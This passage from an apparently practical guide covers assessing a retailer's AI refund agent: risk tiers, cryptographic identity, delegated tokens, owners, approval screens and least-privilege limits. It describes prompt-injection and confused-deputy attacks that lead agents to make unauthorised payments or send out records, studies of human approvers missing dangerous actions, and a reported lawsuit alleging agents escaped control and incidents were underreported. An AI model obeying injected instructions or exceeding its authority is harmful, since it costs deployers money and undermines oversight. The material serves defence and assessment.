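The weights also rest on judgement, so they do not settle these disagreements. AURA's users set their own weights. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possibility, giving 50% to general dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action. They chose the general dimensions by comparing 11 governance frameworks. That comparison shows that the topics are widely accepted, but not how much each should count.

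AIVSS weights all ten factors equally, so memory counts as much as the ability to use high-authority tools. OWASP calls the 0.67 figure for strong safeguards provisional. Its contributors agreed on the figure, and OWASP plans to adjust it as organisations report results. ARC doesn't use weights, but its thresholds depend on how much risk the organisation is willing to take. A team with too many risks on its list could shorten it by raising the thresholds.

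All three have had little validation. Satta Chiris and Mishra report no experiment that compares AURA's scores with actual harm or with other assessors' scores. Khoo and colleagues back each risk in their draft register with a real case or an academic study, but leave testing the risks and controls to future work.

OWASP has had more outside comment, with over 1,000 public responses to an earlier version. In a December 2025 survey, its contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe risk, though the average ratings of the ten risks were fairly close. The survey shows what people involved in the project worry about, but not whether two of them would score the same agent alike.

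AIVSS also may not separate serious risks from lesser ones. It rates seven of its ten worked examples "Critical" and the other three "High". High scores are to be expected, because the examples are deliberately alarming scenarios without safeguards. But if all of a retailer's risks were rated urgent, the ratings would give it little help in deciding which to address first.

Automation can make the results more consistent without making them more accurate. AURA can use a language model to propose the dimensions and scores, and it stores past scores for reuse. The AURA paper acknowledges that models may respond differently when the same question is worded differently. Reusing a stored score avoids that problem, but it also repeats any mistake in the original.

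*ARCvisor* (2025) presents a web tool that produces an ARC assessment from a detailed description of the agent, partly because manual assessments are slow and prone to error. The result still depends on the description, so if someone forgets to mention a payment tool, the assessment will probably understate the risk.

These systems are most useful as checklists that make assessors record their reasons. Deployers should use the band and ignore the decimals, as OWASP advises for scores within the same band. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores of different vulnerabilities, and the same problem arises when the deployer has to combine the criteria.

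A deployer can also run the missing test itself by having two people rate the same agent independently and then compare their ratings. If they cannot agree on a tier, the higher one should stand. The test takes an afternoon, and disagreements often reveal a fact about the agent that only one rater knew.

### The refund agent's tier

The retailer uses Dayos's three questions because they are quick to answer and do not depend on invented weights. Like Dayos, it rates each type of action separately.

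| Action | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Can staff review each one? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an order's status to the email address on the order | Low | Mostly, with a correction | Yes, but it would remove most of the benefit | 1 |
| Send order details to any other address | Moderate | No | Yes, as it should be rare | 2 |
| Refund up to £200 | Moderate | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Yes, at some cost | 2 |
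| Refund more than £200 | High, with no upper limit | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Yes | 3 |

A single mistaken refund of £200 is minor, but if the agent wrongly paid £200 in response to each of the day's 400 emails, the retailer would lose £80,000. The retailer could survive that loss, so it rates the severity of the smaller refunds as "moderate". A smaller business might have to choose "high".

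Splitting refunds at £200 also means the retailer does not have to assume that an untested limit will keep the agent below that amount. It puts larger refunds in tier 3, where the agent must not act at all, and uses the boundary checks to test whether the agent can make one anyway.

The agent as a whole goes into tier 2, the highest tier of any action it is meant to take. Under Dayos's rules, it could look up the order and prepare the refund, but an employee would have to approve the payment. Even if every email led to a refund and each approval took two minutes, approvals would take a little over 13 hours of staff time a day, which a small team could handle. The retailer's current plan has no approval step, so the retailer will have to add one or show that its other controls are good enough to let the agent pay customers alone.

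## Establishing the agent's identity

The identity criterion requires that staff be able to trace every action to one agent and to the person or unit it acted for. The retailer's shared login makes both impossible. If the payment log shows that "support" refunded £180 at 3 a.m., the agent, any employee who knows the password, or someone who stole it could have issued the refund.

An identity system has to give each agent its own name (identification), prove that whoever is using the name is entitled to it (authentication), and determine what the agent may do (authorisation). The identity checks cover who gives the agent its authority, how long that authority lasts and whether the records show it, while the boundary checks cover how much access the agent should have.

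### Issuing and registering an identity

IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. Typically, the agent's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and other systems hold a matching public key. When the agent connects to a payment system, for example, the system sends it a random value. The agent's software signs the value with the private key, and the payment system checks the signature with the public key. The private key is never sent, so an eavesdropper can't capture and reuse it. The private key should stay in the software around the model, because an attacker could use prompt injection to extract anything the model can read.

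An API key, a string of characters that many online services accept as a credential, is much weaker proof of identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, points out that anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends building on existing standards such as SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software.

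It is less obvious what should count as one agent. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. A deployer can do both by giving the agent a permanent name and each run its own number. If the retailer runs ten copies of its refund agent at Christmas and one pays a customer twice, the run number identifies the copy.

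The deployer then enters the agent in its registry, with its purpose, version, permissions, owner and the expiry dates of its credentials. IMDA recommends that one central system both issue and list the identities, to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without anyone managing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and that systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in it. Without such refusals, the registry would include only the agents that people remembered to declare.

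Even a strict registry can miss an agent that runs under an employee's own account. An agent that uses a developer's login looks like the developer to every other system, so no unknown key appears that would reveal it.

### Granting authority and withdrawing it

An agent can act independently or on behalf of a particular person, and IMDA advises recording which. The refund agent acts for the support department when it works through the inbox, and for an employee when that employee asks it to look up an order. It never acts for the customer who requests a refund, because customers have no authority over the retailer's money and so have none to delegate.

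OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, handles delegation with tokens. A server issues the agent a token that sets out what it may do and until when, and each system checks the token before carrying out a request. When the agent acts for a person, the token should identify both.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people cannot give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The agent's own limits also apply, so it should be able to do only what both it and the person it works for are allowed to do. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to £200. If it works for a trainee who may approve only £50, the limit is £50. If it works for a manager who may approve £1,000, the limit is still £200.

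Terminal 3's payroll agent gets its authority from a credential that the human resources director issues before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer. It covers one pay cycle, so a copy stolen in March should be useless in April.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that credentials for high-impact actions be issued only when needed. A year-long key stolen in its first week could work for another 51 weeks, while a stolen 15-minute token would work for 15 minutes at most. Expiry also ends an agent's access when everyone has forgotten about the agent.

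A thief can still do harm with a stolen token in 15 minutes. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, reduces that risk by tying the token to a private key, so a copied token does not work on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens for US government agencies and cloud providers. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

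If a task ends early, someone has to revoke the agent's token. Revocation can fail without anyone noticing, because a system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept a revoked token until it expires. Revoking access is also one way to halt a faulty agent, but it doesn't by itself prove that staff can stop the agent.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Deployers usually choose between four arrangements.

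| Arrangement | What the log shows | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | The team | No set-up | Staff cannot tell the agent's actions from their own, or cut it off without changing everyone's password |
| The user's own credentials | The user | Quick, and the agent can reach no more than the user can | The agent can do everything the user can, in the user's name |
| Separate agent account | The agent | Clear records, and staff can cut off the agent alone | The account does not show whom the agent acted for, and its access may be permanent |
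| Delegated tokens | The agent and the person | Narrow authority that expires | More engineering, and every connected system has to support them |

Speed is the only real argument for a shared login, and NIST rejects credential sharing in every context. Letting the agent use the user's own credentials is easier to defend. A developer may want a coding agent to work on the same files with the same tools, and setting up a separate account for every laptop is tedious. But the agent also gets the rest of the developer's access, which probably includes reading email and releasing software. If the agent deletes something important, the log will list the developer as the one who did it. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access.

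If a person has to approve each delegated token, an agent that asks too often can train its users to tap "approve" just to make the requests stop. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. One remedy in development is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

Many deployers will need both a separate account for the agent and delegated tokens. A token can identify the agent only if the agent has its own identity, and when an agent works through an inbox overnight, no user is present to delegate anything.

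### Agents that serve many people or create other agents

Most login systems assume that one account belongs to one person whose permissions rarely change. IMDA says agents break that assumption when they act for several people with different permissions and when they create further agents to do part of the work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the standards body OpenID Foundation, also lists these as separate open problems.

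An agent that answers a whole company's questions about staff needs access to salaries to serve the head of human resources. If it has a single account with fixed permissions, it has the same access when a trainee asks a question, and only its instructions stop it from answering. A separate token for each request solves part of the problem, because the salary database can then refuse any request made for the trainee.

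An agent with memory can bypass access rules by repeating a salary it saw yesterday to a trainee who isn't allowed to see it, without opening the database again. The deployer therefore has to keep each user's memory separate, or attach the original access rules to whatever the agent stores.

Booth and colleagues raise a harder version of this problem. An agent may combine information that a user is allowed to see into an answer that the user should not see. A list of cancelled desk bookings and a list of expiring laptop leases are harmless separately, but together they might reveal who is about to lose their job. Existing permissions cover the individual records but not the combined answer.

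When an agent creates other agents that use its credentials, the log cannot show which of them acted. Giving each new agent its own credentials avoids this, but the registry then has to handle identities that may last only seconds. The chain of agents can also become long, and authority can increase at each step.

IMDA recommends that authority be non-transferable by default, which seems to rule out sub-agents. A workable reading is that an agent may not hand over its own token but can request a new, narrower one for the sub-agent. For example, an agent with permission to refund one £60 order might create a sub-agent to check the delivery. The sub-agent needs permission to read one tracking record, but not to make payments. Its token should expire no later than the first agent's. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep working after the job has ended.

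The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and is recorded. Staff can then trace the chain of records back to a person. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, should help carry this information between systems.

### The confused deputy

A valid identity shows which agent acted, but it does not make the action legitimate. In a "confused deputy" attack, for example, someone with less authority tricks a trusted program into using its authority on their behalf.

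In the agencies' simplest example, a company gives an agent broad access to its devices so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

In a more elaborate case, an attacker reaches a procurement agent through a minor tool. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents gradually came to treat its actions as trustworthy. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to approve payments that an ordinary user could not approve.

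Nobody has to forge an identity. The payment system correctly identifies the procurement agent and its authority to approve payments, but it does not check whose request led to the payment.

Delegated tokens would stop the insider in the first example, because the system would refuse to let the agent delete firewall logs for someone who isn't allowed to delete them. Delegated tokens offer less protection in the procurement case. If a finance manager asks the agent to pay an invoice, the compromised tool could return a hidden instruction to pay the attacker as well. The agent would still be acting for the manager, so its token would still carry the manager's authority. A token limited to that invoice and payee would block the extra payment, but one that covers payments in general would not.

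The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. This can expose an impostor or a tampered program, but it cannot detect prompt injection, which alters only the model's input and leaves the code unchanged.

The refund agent is exposed to this attack all day, because every customer who emails it wants money that only the retailer can pay out. It makes sense to limit the trainee's requests to the trainee's own authority, but if the same rule applied to customers, the agent could never pay a refund. It has to use the retailer's authority based on a stranger's email. The boundary and safety checks therefore have to determine whether a payment should be made, since the agent's identity can only establish who made it.

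### How far practice has got

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, eventually plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. In mid-November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and listed no such guide.

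The first phase also leaves out agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation. Retailers will encounter these soon, if they haven't already, because a customer can have an AI agent request a refund. NIST acknowledges that companies may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, especially if it uses the customer's login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

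There is little evidence on what deployers do in practice. Based on public comments and conversations with the industry, NIST describes giving agents personal or company credentials as a common pattern, but it provides no figures. It also reports that many vendors are building agent registries and credentials, which shows that deployers will be able to buy them but not that they use them. In its response to a NIST consultation, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

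Large organisations are not necessarily better at identifying their AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. Identification is much easier for a retailer with one agent.

### Testing the agent's identity

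An assessor can run most of the tests below in a day.

| Test | Pass | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Pick 20 actions from the logs of the payment, order and email systems | Each one leads to one agent, one run and the person or unit it acted for | Somebody still shares a login |
| List every credential that software used in the past 30 days and compare it with the registry | Every agent credential has an entry | An undeclared agent, or one that nobody retired |
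| Call a tool with a working key that is not in the registry | The tool refuses | The registry is only a list |
| Ask the agent, as a junior employee, for something only a manager may do | The system refuses, whatever the agent attempts | A confused deputy |
| Reuse a token after its task has ended, and another after revoking it | Both fail | Systems are not checking expiry or revocation |
| Search configuration files, prompts and logs for keys and passwords | None are readable | Anyone with access to those files can pose as the agent |

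The first test should start from the logs of the systems the agent acts on. If the assessor starts from the agent's own log, every action in it will be the agent's, and anything the agent did under another login will be missing.

Results from a test environment can also mislead. Developers often set up separate accounts there, and the agent may pass every check with credentials it will never use in live systems. The assessor needs to repeat at least the tracing and revocation tests with the live credentials.

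### Moving the refund agent off the shared login

The retailer creates an account for the refund agent, gives the agent its own private key, and lists it as the only entry in a new registry. The retailer also sets the payment system to refuse any software that is not in the registry.

For ordinary emails, the log records that the agent acted for the support department. Each payment needs a token that covers one order and one amount and expires after ten minutes. If the retailer adds an approval step, the system will issue the token after an employee approves the payment, so that it doesn't expire during the wait. The token will then carry both the employee's name and the agent's.

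To test the new arrangement without involving customers, staff place 20 orders in the live system and email the agent to request refunds. All 20 refunds can be traced to the agent, the correct run and the support department. However, a search for passwords finds that a backup script still contains the shared login, and the payment system accepts it when the assessor tries it. If the new account failed, the agent could go back to acting as "support" without anyone noticing.

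The retailer deletes the script, changes the team's password and repeats all six tests. This time the agent passes, so it meets the identity criterion, although its registry entry still lists no owner.

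## Assigning an owner and approvers

The refund agent's registry entry still has no owner. The owner has to be able to accept the agent's residual risk, change or withdraw the agent, and answer for what it does.

Accepting the residual risk means agreeing that the organisation will bear a loss of a certain size. A support manager who may approve spending of up to £5,000 lacks the authority to accept the risk of an agent that could lose £80,000 in a day. The World Economic Forum's scheme therefore has a separate risk owner. This separation also helps because the person who benefits from the agent is rarely the best judge of its dangers.

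The owner should be able to change or withdraw the agent without first having to persuade another department. This includes narrowing its permissions, returning it to an earlier version and retiring it.

Whoever answers for an agent must explain a wrong payment to the customer or a regulator and correct it, even if nobody knows the cause. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, several agents share payment approvals, and one payment goes wrong. Each agent makes only part of the decision, and the logs are too fragmented to show which part was at fault. If every agent had an owner but the process as a whole did not, each owner could blame another. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies.

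### Dividing the work inside the organisation

IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide responsibility among four groups.

| Group | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Board members, executives, department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the process for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
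| Cybersecurity teams | Security chiefs, penetration testers | Set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the agent to find weaknesses |
| Users | Employees who rely on the agent's output | Use it responsibly, attend training and report faults |

The duties in the table don't include accepting the residual risk or withdrawing the agent, so a company could assign all of them and still have nobody with the authority to end the deployment.

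PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's cases, comes closer to naming an owner. Its system uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the job is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. The technology risk team advises on controls. An in-house development team, the AI Factory, builds and monitors the system and manages model changes. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

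This division works partly because the agents only write drafts, so a specialist can correct a mistake before it does harm. A refund agent that pays customers directly has no such review unless the retailer adds one. The AI Factory also monitors its own work, so a deployer that copies the arrangement should have somebody else check the monitoring from time to time.

### Suppliers and contracts

Most agents depend on several companies. IMDA recommends that contracts cover security, performance and data protection. It also recommends that deployers ask suppliers for disclosures, narrowly limited keys and logs of tool calls. The table applies this advice to each supplier and adds terms that the other criteria depend on.

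| Supplier | What it provides | What the deployer should secure |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model | Notice before the model changes, time to test the new version, and limits on the use of customers' data |
| Platform provider | The service on which the agent runs | Access to logs, prompt notice of breaches, and a way to cut off the agent at any hour |
| Tool provider | A connected service, such as payments | Separate credentials for the agent, limits on each key, and help with reversing mistakes |
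| System provider | The finished agent, if the deployer buys one | Disclosure of what it can do and how it handles data, performance guarantees, and permission to test it |

The retailer built its own agent on a vendor's model, so it is both the system provider and the deployer.

A small company may not be able to negotiate with a large model developer. IMDA suggests looking for another supplier, building the agent in-house or narrowing its job, for example by withholding sensitive data. Narrowing the job is often the most realistic choice, because it doesn't need the supplier's agreement.

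A contract with the supplier may help the deployer recover money, but customers will still hold the deployer responsible. The deployer may also recover little, since software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees paid over a set period. If a retailer pays £6,000 a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the retailer could recover at most £6,000 of an £80,000 loss.

### Legal responsibility

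Courts and legislators have so far given companies little room to blame their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice, but it would be odd if companies were not also responsible for actions their agents take, such as paying refunds.

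California has since legislated a similar principle. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was also at fault. Test records could therefore help a deployer that took reasonable care, but they could also be used against one that ignored a known fault.

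California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, concerns a developer's tests rather than a customer's deployment. The Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

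These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has been strengthening its safeguards. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager who can watch an agent but not overrule it would not have the necessary authority.

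Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline for most such uses to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline shows the law taking full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Deployers should therefore plan for the same duties at a later date.

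The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but if the retailer sells to customers in the EU, it may have to tell them they are dealing with an AI. That rule took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Mills also warns that a deployer that adapts a purchased system for a high-risk use can take on a provider's heavier duties.

### Which actions need approval

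An owner cannot watch everything an agent does, so other people may have to approve some of its actions. IMDA recommends approval for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- **Unusual actions**, such as opening a database that the job does not normally involve
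- **Actions chosen by the user**, such as purchases above an amount the user has set

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one would not request approval. IMDA advises blocking an action that needs approval by default if no approver is available.

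More approvals do not always make an agent safer, because reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The reviewer can give each action less attention in the second system, even though it looks more cautious. Reviewers may not even agree on which actions are risky. When people labelled 125 agent actions for the paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

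Tencent limits the number of approval requests from its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and each approval lasts for one session. A developer can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but the system requests approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This saves time, but the developer has to rely on the system to detect when a familiar command has become dangerous.

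### What an approver should see

People cannot make a sensible decision about an action if they don't know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, users had approved an action without enough information, often because the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files.

Even a clear description of a single action can hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask to send it. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

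Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
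| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

For the refund agent, the approval prompt should show the customer's claim, the delivery record, any earlier refunds and the relevant rule, rather than just "Approve £180 for order 5521?" These facts should come from the retailer's own systems, because a misled agent might describe a bad payment as a good one.

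### Why approval gets weaker

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many requests. Together they can lead approvers to approve requests out of habit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on this habit. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

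Anthropic used the study to support an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than at work. But a drop from 17% to 5% is hard to dismiss. Outside the experiment, users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. People may pay more attention when judging a whole plan.

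People can approve actions that exceed an agent's task even when they review fewer than 20 actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

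Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Yan also recruited part of the rule-setting group separately, which weakens the comparison. An "ask" rule only postpones a decision, so the deployer should block any action the agent should never take.

Approvers may not notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained hidden defects that passed the visible checks. The programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks with such a defect, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it.

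A recent failure seemed to make the programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an annual training day will not keep approvers alert.

### Measuring whether oversight works

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that approvers are no longer checking.

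Both measures can mislead. A good agent gives people little to reject, so a 2% override rate could result from excellent work or careless review. Response times depend on when timing starts, as *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 real reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%.

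Agents may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that requests were waiting longer in a queue than that reviewers had become more careful. A deployer should therefore measure review time from when the approver opens the request.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a more direct test: add known mistakes to an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. The deployer must make sure that any planted mistakes the reviewer misses cannot take effect.

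Another method tests automation bias itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes counting the cases where someone reaches the right answer, then changes it after seeing wrong advice from a system. A retailer could have approvers judge a few refunds before showing them the agent's recommendation.

If the results are poor, the deployer can send approvers fewer requests, improve the screen or rotate the work. Asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. Approvers should also not gain from saying yes. For example, a bonus for clearing the inbox quickly would reward approving refunds without reading them. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI when doing so took extra effort.

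### How ownership fails

The registry should name one person as the agent's owner, and a deputy. The most common shortcut is probably to name a team, such as customer support, but then each member can reasonably assume that somebody else will answer a call at 3 a.m.

A named owner may also leave or change jobs while the agent keeps running. An assessor can compare the registry with the current staff list, but this finds only owners who have left the company. Owners should therefore confirm every few months that they are still responsible for the agent, and the agent should lose its access if nobody does.

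An owner without power is harder to spot, because the paperwork looks complete. The assessor should ask the owner to remove one of the agent's permissions and then to withdraw the agent. If the owner has to ask a colleague who could refuse, the colleague has the real authority. Even if the owner can withdraw the agent, the assessor should still check separately who can halt it in an emergency.

### The refund agent's owner and approvers

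The retailer names its head of support as the owner, with a deputy to cover holidays. The finance director becomes the risk owner and will accept or reject the residual risk once the other checks are complete. Both confirm their roles in a dated record.

The assessor phones the head of support on a Saturday and asks them to withdraw the agent. The head of support answers but can only send a request to the IT department, which is closed until Monday, so the agent fails the ownership check. The retailer then gives the head of support and the deputy direct control over the agent's account. When the assessor repeats the test the following Saturday, the head of support disables the account without help, and the agent passes the ownership check.

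The approval step is a separate control, and its strength will affect the residual risk. About 120 of the day's 400 emails normally lead to a refund. The retailer wants an employee to approve any refund that is over £50 or looks unusual, which comes to about 30 a day, or an hour's work at two minutes each. The agent would pay the other refunds without approval, but only if it passes the boundary and safety checks. If it then wrongly paid £50 for every email, the loss would be £20,000 rather than £80,000.

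To test the approvers, the retailer mixes 20 planted errors into 150 refund requests from past emails, with the payment system disconnected. It decides beforehand that they must catch at least 16 to pass. The approvers catch 9 when their screen shows only the order number and amount. The retailer adds the customer's claim, the delivery record and any earlier refunds to the screen and repeats the test with 20 new errors, and the approvers catch 17.

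The three they missed all involved customers who had already received a refund under another email address, which the screen did not show. Twenty errors is a small sample, so the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. The retailer keeps the new screen, plans to plant more errors every month, and does not count on approvers to stop every bad payment.

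## Setting boundaries on what the agent can do

Approvers miss some bad requests, so an agent also needs limits that work when nobody is checking. The boundary criterion requires giving the agent only the access its task needs (least privilege) and enforcing those limits whatever the model outputs.

### From a task to a list of limits

"Answers support emails and issues refunds" is too vague to enforce. Someone has to go through the job step by step, list the tools that each step needs, and answer five questions about each tool:

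- Does the agent need to change anything with it, or only to read?
- Which records does the agent need?
- Does the tool connect to anyone outside the organisation?
- How much does the job need the agent to use it, and how often?
- Can staff undo what the agent does with it?

The table gives the retailer's answers for its refund agent.

| Tool | Access | Data | Outside connection | Cap | Can staff undo it? |
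|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support inbox | Read | The email it is answering | Anyone can write in | One email per run | Nothing to undo |
| Order database | Read | Orders of the customer who wrote | None | One customer per run | Nothing to undo |
| Parcel tracking | Read | The parcel in that order | The courier | One order at a time | Nothing to undo |
| Refunds | Write | The payment for that order | The customer's bank | £200 per refund, 30 refunds an hour | Only if the customer cooperates |
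| Replies | Write | The email address on the order | The customer | One reply per email | No |

An allow list lets the agent use only what is on the list. A deny list permits everything except forbidden actions, so it fails as soon as the agent does something nobody thought to forbid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, but warn that an outdated list can leave an agent with access it should not have.

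Deployers often give an agent the right tool but access to more data than it needs. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Other tools are unnecessary. IMDA points out that a coding assistant may not need a general web search if it already has the latest documentation. It also suggests building separate agents for separate functions, such as IT support and human resources, which keeps each agent's list of tools short.

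A cap on the value of each action limits the damage from one mistake, and a cap on the number of actions per hour limits how fast mistakes add up. A sensible hourly cap is slightly above the number of actions in the busiest normal hour, because a much higher one would rarely stop anything. The wording of a cap also affects what it prevents. A limit of £200 per payment allows two payments of £150 for the same order, and if an hourly cap applies to each copy of the agent separately, starting a second copy doubles the total allowed.

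The design of a tool can also restrict the agent. IMDA recommends tools that accept only strict input formats. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always pays the card used for the order, the agent cannot send money to a different account.

### Making actions easier to undo

Reversibility helped to set the agent's risk tier, but a deployer can also make some actions easier to reverse. A "delete" tool can move files to a folder that staff empty after 30 days. An email tool can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, although the delay is useful only if somebody checks the messages before they go out.

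An agent may be unable to undo its own action because it lacks the necessary permission or because circumstances have changed. For example, an agent that cancels a booking may be unable to restore it if somebody else has taken the place. The assessor should therefore have staff perform and then reverse one action of each type that the deployer has listed as reversible. This should include restoring data from any backup the deployer relies on, because an untested backup is weak evidence that the data can be recovered.

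### Why instructions are not enough

In the agencies' patching example, an insider got an agent to "clean up" the firewall logs. Delegated tokens would stop that insider, but not someone who had taken over the account of an administrator allowed to delete logs. The company's more basic mistake was giving a patching agent broad write access across the file system.

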